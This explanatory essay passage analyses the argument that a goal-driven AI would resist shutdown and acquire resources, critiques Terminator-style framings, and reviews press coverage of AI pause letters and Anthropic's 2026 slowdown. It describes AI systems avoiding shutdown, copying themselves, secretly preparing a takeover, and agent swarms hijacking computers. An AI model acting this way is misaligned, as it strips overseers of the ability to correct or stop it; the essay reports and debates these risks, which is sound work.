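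2. It wins no games while it is off. Suppose it expects to win 90 of its next 100 games if it keeps running and none if someone unplugs it. Preventing the unplugging is then worth 90 wins, and the system will do it if it can do so at a lower cost than that.
3. More money or computing power gives it more options without taking any away. Its best plan with them is at least as good as its best plan without them, and usually better.
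4. Steps 2 and 3 don't depend on chess. If the score counts cured patients or tonnes of carbon removed from the air, the calculation comes out the same way.
5. People may want to turn the system off or use the same resources for something else. Unless its goal gives weight to what they want, it has a reason to get round them.

The argument shows only that such a system would have a reason to resist. To act on that reason, the system must also be able to represent its own shutdown, plan far enough ahead to work out that preventing it would serve its goal, and have some means of preventing it. An ordinary chess program represents only a board and 32 pieces, and meets none of these conditions. The argument also doesn't show that resistance would lead to extinction. A system could avoid shutdown by copying itself to another computer, which would be a loss of control but wouldn't kill anyone.

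Not every design leads to this result. Russell wants to replace fixed objectives with the vague aim of being helpful to humans, so that the machine has to keep asking questions and watching what people do. A machine that is unsure what people want has a reason to let them switch it off, since a person who tries to do so probably has information it lacks. Fortson objected that a vastly superior machine might not go on serving us. Russell answered that only a human would assume machines must treat us as we have treated lesser species. According to Air Mail's summary of his view in August 2026, he still thinks the biggest challenge is how we have been thinking about the machines, rather than what they think of us.

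Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, the technique behind most current AI, disliked the films for different reasons. In BBC News' *Why Terminator*, published when *Terminator: Dark Fate* came out in 2019, he said they didn't fit how researchers build AI systems. He thought superintelligence was very far off and perhaps impossible, and noted that the best systems of the day couldn't have controlled a mouse's body. He worried more about people using AI for surveillance and war. Edward Grefenstette, then at Facebook, said uncontrollable, all-powerful AI was "not going to happen", because progress was confined to specific skills in controlled domains.

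That description no longer fits, because a single language model can now write, program and answer questions on almost any subject. Bengio has since become an influential spokesman on existential risk, as Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) note, so his 2019 estimate of how far off the danger was is no longer persuasive. His point about how people build AI systems still holds, and anyone who now shares his fears can also think the films misleading.

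### The people behind the machine

Deborah Johnson, who studies technology and society at the University of Virginia, and the computer scientist Mario Verdicchio think that fear of runaway AI comes mostly from overlooking the people involved, which they call "sociotechnical blindness" in *AI Anxiety*. A trading program is only lines of code until someone connects it to a stock exchange, where other people accept what it does as buying and selling. They compare imagining AI that carries on without people to imagining bots still trading on an exchange after every company has closed and nobody wants to make money any more.

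This is a better objection to the extinction claim than to the loss-of-control argument. A system that depended on people to run its power stations would have a reason to keep them alive, but not to obey them. Butler expected much the same of his machines.

The word "autonomous" also causes confusion. In *Reframing AI Discourse*, Johnson and Verdicchio (2017) call a machine autonomous if it chooses its actions while it is running, in response to its surroundings and without human help. A trading program that picks between two equally good companies is more autonomous than one that asks its owner, but it has nothing like a person's freedom to choose. An autonomous machine's choices may be hard to predict, but they stay within the limits of what it is built to do. A Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, may take an unpredictable path across the floor, but it can't fly because it doesn't have the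 parts.

Omohundro imagines a chess robot that kills the person who tries to unplug it and robs banks to pay for chess books. Johnson and Verdicchio argue that playing chess doesn't require sensors that can locate a human body or an arm that can stab one, so somebody must have added them, and that person is responsible for what happens. They make the same point about Microsoft's Twitter chatbot, which picked up racial slurs from users but never learned to get into their bank accounts.

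Johnson and Verdicchio are right about responsibility, but their argument about limits works much better for a Roomba than for current AI. A language model with a web browser and permission to run programs has limits too, but within them it can send messages, copy files and move money without anyone writing a separate instruction for each action. Johnson and Verdicchio accept that a harmful command could get into a robot's memory through machine learning, in which case the system could do something that none of its designers chose or even knew about. The designers would still be to blame, but that wouldn't help anyone stop the system.

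Johnson and Verdicchio are also closer to Russell than their tone suggests. They accept that humans can lose control of AI whose limits are badly set, and that turning it off will be more disruptive as people come to depend on it. But their adage is "follow the humans", and they want us to worry about the people who decide when a system has been tested enough.

### What "the AI decided" leaves out

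The uprising picture also encourages anthropomorphism, which means attributing human motives, feelings or consciousness to things that may lack them. People do this readily. In a classic experiment, viewers described moving triangles and circles as chasing, fighting and escaping. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) reviews the research and lists 21 concerns in five groups. They include believing a chatbot because it sounds confident, becoming attached to it, losing skills through disuse, misplacing moral responsibility, and weakening oversight inside organisations.

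The last two matter most here. When a manager says that "the AI decided", listeners may forget who designed the system, who bought it and who configured it. Freire and colleagues cite experimental work by Petersen and Almor, who found that people divide responsibility for harm between an AI system and its creators differently depending on whether the system is described as an agent or as an instrument. Films about vengeful machines present AI as an agent in an extreme form.

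The goal-conflict argument is phrased in terms of what a system has reason to do, but it doesn't make the same mistake, because the five steps above need only a system that compares expected scores. Johnson and Verdicchio disagree, and object that Omohundro treats a metaphor, the robot's "drive" to protect itself, as literally true. But the philosopher Daniel Dennett made a point about chess programs that also applies here. The easiest way to predict a program's next move is to say that it wants to protect its queen, and people can say this without taking a view on whether it has a mind.

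Freire and colleagues offer the term "agentic tool" for a system that pursues specified goals with some independence while people set its objectives and the conditions of its use. This is a sensible compromise between the historian Yuval Harari's view that AI is an agent and not a tool, and the opposite view in the Oxford Internet Institute's *AI is not an agent*. Someone remains answerable for an agentic tool, but it can still do things they didn't foresee.

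Parra-Orlandoni (2026) argues in *AI, the Shadow Prince* that everyone is waiting for the wrong event, the day the machine "wakes up", as she did herself for years. Meanwhile, governments use AI to draft laws, courts use it to assess defendants and banks use it to allocate credit. She compares AI to the ministers Machiavelli warned about, who gain power because the ruler can no longer govern without them. People hand over authority in thousands of small steps because it is convenient. She thinks an unconscious ruler would be worse than a conscious one, because we could at least appeal to a conscious ruler's sympathy or self-interest.

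Her remedy puts her at odds with the other critics. She wants us to treat AI as a fourth political actor, alongside government, business and the people, because calling it a mere tool is like calling a corporation a mere tool of its shareholders. The comparison helps to explain how institutions come to depend on AI, but it is misleading about accountability. A court can fine a corporation, whereas an AI system, as she says, has no "skin in the game". When she writes that the AI minister "signs the decrees", she leaves out the official who let it sign, which is the omission Freire and colleagues warn about.

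### The stories nobody tells

For *Expert views about missing AI narratives* (2022), Chubb, Reed and Cowling interviewed 25 academics in the summer of 2020 about which stories about AI dominate and which are missing. The interviewees all worked on AI and its future, in fields from engineering to literature. They mentioned *The Terminator* more often than any other fiction, followed by HAL from *2001*. They complained that these stories usually leave out the designers, programmers and operators, so that only man against machine remains. One scientist suggested replacing the word "AI" with "software" to see if the story still makes sense. Another called HAL's murders "an error of specification", because the system ranked the mission above the lives of the crew.

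The missing stories were mostly undramatic. AI does much of its useful work in factories, farms, supply chains and postal sorting, which stories seldom cover. One interviewee with very poor eyesight longed for self-driving cars, while their partner distrusted computers and hated the idea. An uprising story leaves out this kind of real conflict about AI because both sides are human.

The study records what experts believe about the stories in circulation, and experts can be wrong about that, since counts of news coverage find far more about business than about killer robots. Some of the interviewees' confident claims about AI also look weaker now. Almost all of them thought that superintelligence belonged in fiction, and one called the idea of AI substituting for humans "absolute nonsense" two years before ChatGPT was released. The complaint about invisible programmers doesn't depend on the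 experts being right about these things. e-flux's *Do Androids Dream of AGI?* similarly argues that the best-known fiction focuses on rebellious machines rather than the economics of automation. That is true of *The Terminator* but not of *R.U.R.*, whose managers discuss the price of labour at length.

### What the research papers assume

Academic papers share some of the film picture's weaknesses. Bareis and colleagues searched two large databases in September 2024 and analysed what 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI took for granted. At least two of the three reviewers read each paper.

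A considerable share of the papers connected loss of control with machines becoming conscious, sentient or self-aware, and usually took this for granted. One expected AI to develop motivations once it became aware of "its own mortality". Russell and the Future of Life Institute can say that their argument doesn't depend on machines becoming conscious, but the belief that they will isn't confined to Hollywood. Whether machines could ever be conscious is an open question. Freire and colleagues cite a survey in which AI researchers gave a median probability of 1 per cent that AI systems with subjective experience existed in 2024, and 70 per cent that they would by 2100.

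The papers also differ on how fast AI would advance. Some predict an intelligence explosion, in which an AI improves itself, becomes better at improving itself and leaves humans behind almost at once. The philosopher David Thorstad doubts this, citing physical limits on chips and falling returns to research. Russell told Fortson to expect a steady series of advances and no "big bang". The speed would affect how much warning people get, but a capable enough system could have a reason to avoid shutdown even without an explosion.

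Estimates of the risk of an AI catastrophe vary widely. One paper argues that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100. Another suggests that agents built on language models could reduce the risk of catastrophe to about 0.05 per cent. Bareis and colleagues think such numbers make guesses look precise, and the gap between these two estimates supports their view.

Bareis and colleagues' most damaging finding is that almost none of the papers in their sample discuss the investment, chips, data centres and politics that any advanced AI would depend on, which is an example of sociotechnical blindness. They conclude that the futures these papers describe are better seen as "wishful worries" than as plausible trajectories that policymakers should put first. That conclusion goes too far. They have shown that many papers rest on weak assumptions, but the goal-conflict argument doesn't rely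 on consciousness, an intelligence explosion or a precise probability. They also acknowledge that their sample leaves out the blogs and books where much of the debate takes place.

### Skynet feature by feature

Comparing Skynet with a researcher's scenario and an everyday harm helps show which parts of the film picture matter. In the scenario from Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), as Johnson and Verdicchio summarise it, an AI that can improve itself plans in secret until it is strong enough to strike openly, and humans end up irrelevant, enslaved or extinct. The everyday harm is a hypothetical case, based on one of Parra-Orlandoni's examples, in which a bank's software wrongly rates everyone from one social group as a bad credit risk.

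| Feature | Skynet | Bostrom's scenario | The bank's software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-awareness | Arrives just before the attack | Not needed | None |
| Motive | Sees all people as a threat | To achieve its long-term goals | None, it only predicts who will repay |
| Body | None, but it commands robot soldiers | None needed, it acquires resources | None |
| Speed | Decides in a microsecond, then fights for decades | Long secret preparation, then a sudden strike | Instant decisions, harm that builds up over years |
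| Unity | One network against all of humanity | One system, with humans in the way | People on both sides: lender and applicants |
| Human role | Hands over the weapons, then panics | Builds the system, then loses any say | Buys it, sets its rules and can turn it off |

Self-awareness is the easiest feature of *Terminator 2* to remove, because a defence computer that could foresee its own shutdown would have a reason to prevent it even if it weren't self-aware. In the film, Skynet becomes self-aware at 2.14 a.m. on 29 August 1997, 25 days after it goes online. Even commentators who interpret the film politically tend to keep this part of the story. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Skynet Isn’t Sci-Fi* (2026) uses Skynet as a thought experiment about how governments fail to notice new dangers or to act on them, and then applies the lesson to the possibility that AI becomes sentient.

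The sequel shows the human role better than critics allow. People pass the Skynet funding bill and remove human decisions from strategic defence. These are the sort of choices that Johnson and Verdicchio want us to watch. But once the bombs fall, little of the story is about who made those choices, and everyone left alive is on the same side.

Unlike in the other two cases, nobody has lost control of the bank's software, a difference that has nothing to do with technology. The bank could turn the software off but has little reason to, and the applicants, who have good reason to want it off, cannot do so. Better control over AI would help them only if it came with some control over the bank.

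### In defence of the Terminator

Some people who fear an AI takeover think the comparison with *The Terminator* is fair. skluug, who claims no expertise, made the case on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site about how to do the most good. The post starts from a 2021 podcast in which Matt Yglesias asked the journalist Kelsey Piper whether the *Terminator* scenario was "for real". Piper replied that AI risk doesn't look much like the film, and called the idea of robots developing "a deep loathing for humanity" ridiculous. skluug would have said yes, except for the time travel, because both the film and the serious argument assume that we may build AI more powerful than ourselves and that it may not share our goals.

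skluug also points out that Skynet doesn't hate anyone. In both films it attacks to protect itself, which looks a lot like step 2 of the goal-conflict argument. Piper and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has mocked the idea of machines that spontaneously turn nasty, were therefore objecting to something that isn't in the film.

The post's best evidence comes from Paul Christiano, a researcher who has described two ways AI could cause a catastrophe. A Vox article used them to argue that an AI disaster would not look like *The Terminator*. The article took the "influence" that AI systems seek in his second scenario to mean persuasion. Christiano replied that control of the military was a central example of what he meant, and that this scenario "really is more like Terminator".

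skluug concedes that the film hardly attempts superintelligence. Skynet never does anything especially clever, and humans get a roughly fair fight, because otherwise there would be no film. On that point the real danger would be "worse than Terminator". skluug also suspects that people who reject the comparison mainly want to avoid sounding crazy. If they deny the likeness and then describe machines that wipe out humanity, their listeners will wonder what they are hiding. This is plausible, but skluug has no evidence of how listeners actually react.

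The defence works for two of the six features, fully for the human role and mostly for the motive. People really might give a computer control of weapons and then find they can't take it back. Skynet does resist shutdown without hatred, but the film never shows what goal its survival serves. In the researchers' argument, survival is only a means to some other goal, such as winning at chess, so the argument applies even to machines nobody designed to fight. HAL, who kills to protect a mission, illustrates this better.

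The other four features have little support. AI could do harm without an awakening or robot soldiers, and the speed is disputed. A united humanity is the least realistic feature, since people are already on different sides over something as ordinary as a loan. Someone who says that AI risk is like *The Terminator* may mean only that a machine could have reasons to resist us, but the listener is likely to picture the metal skeleton as well.

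## What did the press make of the letters calling for a halt to AI development?

In March 2023 a campaign group called for a halt to the training of only the most powerful AI models. More appeals followed, and by 2026 some came from AI companies. Counts of news coverage measure how often journalists write about catastrophe, but not who raised the subject. This is easier to check with an open letter, because readers can compare its text with the reports about it.

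### What the pause letter requested

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 22 March and usually known as the pause letter, made a fairly narrow request. The institute called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best language model, for at least six months, but said this did not mean a pause on AI development in general. It wanted a public pause that outsiders could verify, and a government moratorium if the laboratories didn't act quickly. During the six months, developers and independent experts would write shared safety rules, which outside experts would audit. The institute also wanted new regulators, tracking of large computing facilities, watermarks to identify synthetic material, liability for harm caused by AI and public money for safety research.

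The letter presents the dangers as four questions. The first is whether to let machines spread propaganda on a huge scale, and the second is whether to hand every job over to them, even the work people find fulfilling. The third is whether to create non-human minds that could one day "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", and the fourth is whether to risk losing control of civilisation. The institute insists that nobody should leave such decisions to "unelected tech leaders".

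The first two questions are about harms that AI could already do in 2023, at least on a small scale. The third is close to Butler's fitter rival, and it is the only part of the letter that resembles the uprising story, with machines that have minds on one side and "us" on the other. The fourth is the loss-of-control argument in one line. The letter contains no robots, hatred or war, and the word "extinction" does not appear. Existential risk comes up only in the titles of works in a footnote and in some signatories' job descriptions. In Entman's terms, the problem is a race that nobody controls, the cause is competition between companies, and the remedy is regulation.

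The language is still far from calm, and journalists looking for a frightening sentence could quote one directly. The institute describes an "out-of-control race" to build "digital minds" that even their creators cannot understand, predict or reliably control.

### Musk, Wozniak and the end of the world

Bengio and Russell head the institute's list of prominent signatories. Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, is fourth and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak is fifth. Fortune (2023) put Musk and Wozniak in its first sentence, under a photograph of Musk, and the first six people it named were all entrepreneurs or executives. Its account of the request was largely accurate, except that it extended the moratorium to "advanced A.I. systems" in general. The professors, who made up most of the institute's list, were mentioned later or not at all in the public discussion.

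There was also some confusion about who had signed. In an FAQ published on 31 March, the Future of Life Institute explained that someone had shared the letter on social media before its planned release, and that pranksters or opponents had added the names of people who had not signed. It had since checked the names at the top. It also admitted that not all the signatories agreed with the letter "a hundred percent", though their disagreement was greater than that phrase suggests.

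On 29 March TIME published an article by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had chosen not to sign the letter because he thought it understated the danger and asked for too little. He wanted an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies, and thought states should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by air strike. He expected that "literally everyone on Earth" would die if someone built a superhuman AI under anything like current conditions. Nate Soares, the executive director of the research institute where Yudkowsky works, had signed the letter.

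The next day, a Fox News reporter read out Yudkowsky's prediction at a White House press briefing and asked the press secretary about it, to some laughter. The reporter quoted him accurately, but the subject had moved from a six-month pause to the death of everyone on Earth. Yudkowsky disagreed with the letter, but people who heard about it and his prediction in the same week could easily attribute the prediction to the signatories.

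Some signatories also made stronger claims in their own articles than any in the letter they had signed. *Generative AI Adoption in Postsecondary Education, AI Hype, and ChatGPT's Launch* (2025) places the letter among a series of "sensational" news events and quotes Yuval Harari, sixth on the institute's list, who wrote that new AI tools "threaten the survival of human civilisation". The paper treats his claim as part of the same wave of hype as beliefs about AI sentience, but does not examine whether the claims depend on each other.

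No laboratory paused. Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) reported six months after the letter that development was "still charging ahead", but judged that the letter had made it more normal to voice deep fears about AI. As evidence, it cited voters who had begun to tell pollsters they were worried. Those voters had also had six more months of ChatGPT, so the letter may be only partly responsible.

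Ryazanov and colleagues found that in the six months after ChatGPT's launch, references to a risky situation grew more than references to someone or something at risk. Because a reference to a risky situation doesn't have to specify who might suffer, this result fits the idea that the press reduced the letter's four questions to a general sense of danger. But the study covers all AI news, and the change could have happened without the letter. A count of how often reports on the letter mentioned each question would be better evidence, but none seems to exist.

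### Why the early signatories signed

For *Why They're Worried*, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) asked people who had signed the letter whether they expected a catastrophe. The two did the study for a course while they were students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). They sent 143 emails, to the first hundred signatories with public email addresses and to nearly every early signatory connected with MIT. They received 37 contributions and spoke personally with 21 signatories. People without time for a half-hour interview could fill in one of two online forms, which asked them to rate statements from 1 to 5. The interviewees came from five continents and included retired academics, active researchers, law professors and chief executives. All of them approved the way the paper presented their views.

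Almost none of the signatories had signed in the hope of getting a six-month pause. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, doubted that any of them had expected one. Ricardo Baeza-Yates, a research director at Northeastern University, thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi "disagreed with almost every line", and another signatory, who was anonymous, hadn't read the whole letter.

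The signatories wanted attention. Some hoped to give developers an excuse to be careful in a race that no developer could leave on its own. Others wanted to push regulators to act, or to make the public notice how little anyone understood the new systems. They were trying to use the agenda-setting power of the press, its influence on which issues people and governments think matter. Baeza-Yates signed partly because the main names gave the letter "a potential for public impact", and Perilli thought nothing else would have attracted so much media coverage.

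A large majority of those interviewed did not expect an apocalypse. "Doomsday is not upon us," Vardi told the students, adding that he took no position on whether it was coming. Most interviewees brought up lost jobs. Others worried about propaganda, fraud, people's attachment to chatbots, badly paid moderators and data labellers in poor countries, and the power of a few companies. Very few mentioned the environment. James Koppel, a software researcher, was among the few whose main worry was existential risk. He argued that even a 1 per cent chance of wiping out humanity would be reason enough not to build more powerful systems.

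But the loss-of-control argument was much more popular than the extinction claim. Struckman and Kupiec trace nearly all the interviewees' fears to one source, that nobody understands how the models work or can tell them exactly what people want. Andrew Barto, a founder of reinforcement learning (in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards), described Russell's Midas problem almost exactly. Alessandro Saffiotti, a robotics professor, said people were building systems too complex to understand and control. Vardi and two others even raised the idea of regulating advanced AI as tightly as nuclear and biological weapons, which someone can favor without expecting extinction.

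The study has limits. About three-quarters of the people the students wrote to did not contribute, and MIT was overrepresented. The paper mostly describes the balance of opinion in words such as "few" and "many". Neither form asked directly about extinction. The closest question was whether unintentional misalignment was a greater concern than malicious use, so the finding about apocalypse depends on what people chose to mention. The sample also comes from the earliest signers, and the thousands who signed after the publicity may have had different reasons.

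Even the number of signatures is uncertain. Struckman and Kupiec report more than 50,000 within two months, while the institute's own copy of 5 May lists 27,565, perhaps because the institute was still checking names. But the study is good enough to show that not everyone who signed endorsed the extinction claim. The press made it easy to assume they all did by quoting Musk and Max Tegmark, the institute's president, and hardly anyone else.

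### Twenty-two words about extinction

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement saying that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Common Dreams' *Experts Urge Action to Mitigate 'Risk of Extinction From AI'* counted 80 AI scientists and more than 200 other notable figures among the signatories. They included the heads of three leading AI companies, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, as well as Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of deep learning.

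The press had little to exaggerate here. Common Dreams and The New York Times both quoted the key phrase in their headlines, and the Times attributed the warning to industry leaders. A calmer headline would have had to leave out what the statement was about. The comparison with nuclear war also came from the signatories, which matters when researchers count such comparisons as signs of alarm in the newspapers.

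The statement is too short to explain how AI could kill everyone, how likely this is or what anyone should do about it. Its brevity probably helped the organisers, since people with very different views could agree on one sentence. But it also left readers to imagine how AI might cause extinction, and the best-known story about that is *The Terminator*.

The one-sentence statement doesn't ask for a pause either, but Common Dreams ran a line above its report about a growing number of experts "calling for a pause". That was true of the people who had signed the March letter, but it was a poor description of the statement, whose signatories included the executives who would have had to carry out a pause.

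### One news agency report, several headlines

The Future of Life Institute's next big appeal, the *Statement on Superintelligence* of October 2025, was stricter than the pause letter. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that this will be done "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it. The ban has no time limit, so it could last for ever, but it would not affect AI tools that fall short of superintelligence.

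This time extinction appears in the text, in a short preamble rather than in the demand itself. The preamble lists concerns that superintelligence has raised, including people becoming economically obsolete and losing power, risks to freedom, civil liberties, dignity, control and national security, and "even potential human extinction". A reader who checks only the two conditions will miss this and may accuse journalists of making it up.

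The list of names was even more useful to editors than the one in 2023. Prince Harry, Meghan and Donald Trump's former chief strategist Steve Bannon signed, along with Wozniak, Hinton, religious leaders and five Nobel laureates. The Center for AI Safety called it the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety. The statement had more than 15,000 signatures on its first day and eventually 71,390, of which 5,000 came from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō. Mowshowitz's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* cites the institute's own polling, in which 64 per cent agreed with the idea and 5 per cent supported the status quo.

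The Associated Press (AP), a news agency whose reports other outlets reprint under their own headlines, covered the statement on the day it appeared. Because the report is the same in each outlet, the headlines allow a fairly clean comparison. The headline from PBS, the American public broadcaster, named Harry and Meghan and the proposed ban. Fortune's headline added that the ban should come "before it destroys the world".

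Fortune's headline had some basis, since the preamble mentions extinction and the agency's opening sentence already described superintelligence as a threat to humanity. But the headline keeps only the last and most tentative item in the preamble, dropping the others, including the loss of jobs and civil liberties. The word "before" also implies that the destruction will happen unless someone prevents it, whereas the institute wrote "potential".

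Other outlets paid more attention to who had signed than to the danger. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) opens with Harry, Meghan, Bannon and Hinton, then quotes the condition about scientific consensus but not the one about public support. It also describes a ban until the technology "can be deployed safely", although the signatories object to developing it, not just deploying it. Futurism's *Steves Unite* takes its headline from the first name that Bannon and Wozniak share. It calls the signatories "staggeringly idiosyncratic" but reports both conditions correctly.

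The organisers contributed to this coverage. The Future of Life Institute put scientists first in the title of its press release, but the first of its additional quotations came from Prince Harry. In its newsletter, it proudly listed the outlets that had covered the statement and shared a Fox comment that "this thing could fly off the handle". Like many campaigners, it seems to have decided that attention was worth some loss of accuracy.

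### The petitions of 2026

By the summer of 2026, most of the new appeals came from people inside the AI industry. In June, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, suggested a global mechanism for slowing or even pausing AI development, loosely modeled on nuclear missile agreements. It insisted that the other leading laboratories would have to take part and that outsiders would need a way to check compliance. Scientific American ran the headline *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. One of those critics, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa, did not think Anthropic's proposal was a genuine call to slow down.

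*We Must Act Now*, a statement of 13 July, warned of an economic transformation that could be larger than the Industrial Revolution and much faster. More than 200 economists, AI researchers, executives and Nobel laureates signed it, according to the international law firm CMS (2026). The statement expresses the old fear of machines as competitors, and it shows that a warning about AI can be dramatic without being about control or extinction.

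Employees of AI companies signed the largest petition of the summer, *Pacing the Frontier*, which appeared on 28 July. A copy of the list from that day has 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous (akrolsmir, 2026). Willison (2026) gives a later total of 1,324, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The signatories argue that society may need "the option to buy time", but that no company or country wants to slow down alone and nobody has the tools to slow everyone down together. They ask the American government to support an international effort to develop such tools. Communicate Online's *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates* quotes this request at some length.

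Most reports correctly described the petition as a request for the means to slow AI development, not for a slowdown itself. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, wrote for Fortune that the signatories wanted tools to slow development "if it ever becomes necessary". The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* noted that they were asking for neither a stop nor a pause. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described the problem as one of competition, as the signatories had. It also reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had told journalists that his company helped shape the petition's wording.

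The magazine that had warned of a destroyed world nine months earlier now wrote about workers asking Washington for help with a plan. The coverage may have changed because the text is dry and technical, or because business reporters already knew the signatories as sources. Both the text and the signatories were different this time, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

### Rogue swarms and an apocalypse warning

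In September 2026 Amodei himself argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the whole industry should improve its models more slowly, so that work on preventing harm could keep up. The essay lists loss of control, cyberattacks, bioterrorism and economic disruption as risks. Anthropic had already made temporary changes to its own pace. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that these changes were a good first step but no substitute for predictable slowing that outsiders could verify.

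Amodei's passage about swarms of AI agents was bound to attract journalists. Two months earlier, a large group of OpenAI's agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Downes, 2026) quotes Amodei's fear that a more capable swarm might be able to seize the whole internet within six to twelve months, using a "persistent botnet", a network of hijacked computers. He put the possible cost at hundreds of billions of dollars.

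CBS News' *Anthropic CEO calls for slowdown of AI development amid safety concerns* has a sober headline, but in the summary accompanying the article, Amodei warns of "rogue AI agents" that might seize the internet "in as little as six months". The summary gives only the shorter end of his time range. It also omits the botnet and the dollar estimate, which suggested that he was describing a very expensive computer crime. Shortening the warning made it more alarming, though every word CBS used has some basis in the original.

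Sceptics are not the only ones who use the word "apocalypse". It appears in the headline of Olson (2026), *Anthropic's AI apocalypse warning is much too weak*, a Bloomberg column that Newsday reprinted. There the essay is described as a warning of the end of the world and criticised for not going far enough. The word also has a long religious history, and some critics think the fear of an AI takeover does too.

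### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Anthropic wanted the time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees to alignment and related projects. The delay did not affect models already on sale.

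Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research on making later models more capable. The wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. It is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei proposed for the law.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the AI industry should slow down enough to get through a dangerous period. He calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build the technology first, its benefits are great and he thinks it can be safe. The proposed legislation would require companies to assess risks, submit to testing and admit independent evaluators, and it would allow the authorities to block models whose safety has not kept up with their abilities.

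ABC News reprinted AP's sober report on all this as *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). The story explains what alignment means and gives Amodei's argument that six weeks is "substantial" in an industry where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. It also quotes his denial that any particular incident led to the decision, without which a reader of the headline might well have thought that Anthropic had found something frightening.

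*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026), published by Axios, used equally flat language. Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026), which republished part of a TechCrunch report, stressed legislation. Android Authority's *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) came closest to film imagery. It begins with models that "break out of their testing sandboxes" before it gets to the delay.

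| Report | Amodei's essay | Action in the headline | Danger in the headline |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBS News | September | Call for a slowdown | "Safety concerns" |
| Olson, Bloomberg column | September | A warning that is too weak | "AI apocalypse" |
| ABC News, from AP | November | Training delayed | "Safety concerns" |
| Lotz, Axios | November | Training delayed, guardrails proposed | None |
| Rojas, GCN | November | Pretraining delayed to January | None |
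| Gangwar, Android Authority | November | Next model delayed | None |
| Slashdot, from TechCrunch | November | Next model delayed, laws proposed | None |

Only one of these seven headlines refers to an apocalypse, and it ran on an opinion column, though seven are too few to represent all the coverage. If anything, several overstated the news in another way. For example, "Delays its next model" suggests a later release, but Amodei had announced only a later start to training.

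Semblen, a service that compares news reports, tracked the coverage on its page *Anthropic delays training of next AI model*. By 1 December it had found the story in 8 of the 37 national American outlets it follows, and in only one of 18 left-leaning and one of 13 right-leaning sites. It found that eight reports mentioned the sharp rise in Anthropic's shares, which AP put at 15.9 per cent, and seven did not. By its count, only four reported the proposal to let governments block risky training or releases, while eight did not. These lists are incomplete, since AP's report includes the proposal but is not among the four. Still, they suggest that business reporters treated the essay largely as business news, as is usual in AI coverage.

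Most of the critics in these reports wanted more than Amodei had offered. Semblen notes that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar renewed their call for a ban on superintelligent AI. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who signed the pause letter, had compared Amodei's September proposal to slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 50 while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, corrected the second figure to 85. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complained that Amodei hardly argues for his claim that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. Germany's digital minister, by contrast, did not want a slowdown at Europe's expense.

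### Who made the warnings sound worse?

The language became more extreme in several ways. In some cases, journalists turned reasonable warnings into science fiction, which is the explanation critics of the coverage often give.

Much of the alarming language came from the writers themselves. The Center for AI Safety chose the word "extinction", and Amodei wrote about a swarm taking over the entire internet. The pause letter is milder, but its phrase about "nonhuman minds" that might replace us resembles the language of film posters. Anyone can check the originals, so the evidence is very strong. It doesn't show that the writers were wrong to use such words, because if they believe extinction is possible, leaving it out would be misleading.

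There is also solid evidence that editors exaggerated the danger. Fortune's headline on the AP report and the CBS summary both made a danger sound more certain or more imminent than the source had. But these are single examples, so they don't show how often this happens. The coverage of Anthropic's delay shows that editors can also leave the danger out.

Famous signatories clearly affected whom journalists named in the first paragraph, but it is much less clear that they made the coverage more frightening. Musk had been warning about AI for years, and his reputation for alarm probably did affect the coverage. But Harry, Meghan, Steve Bannon and Steve Wozniak made the 2025 statement sound more odd than apocalyptic. Journalists were not solely responsible for the emphasis on celebrities. The organisers had recruited them, and some scientists signed expecting well-known names to bring publicity.

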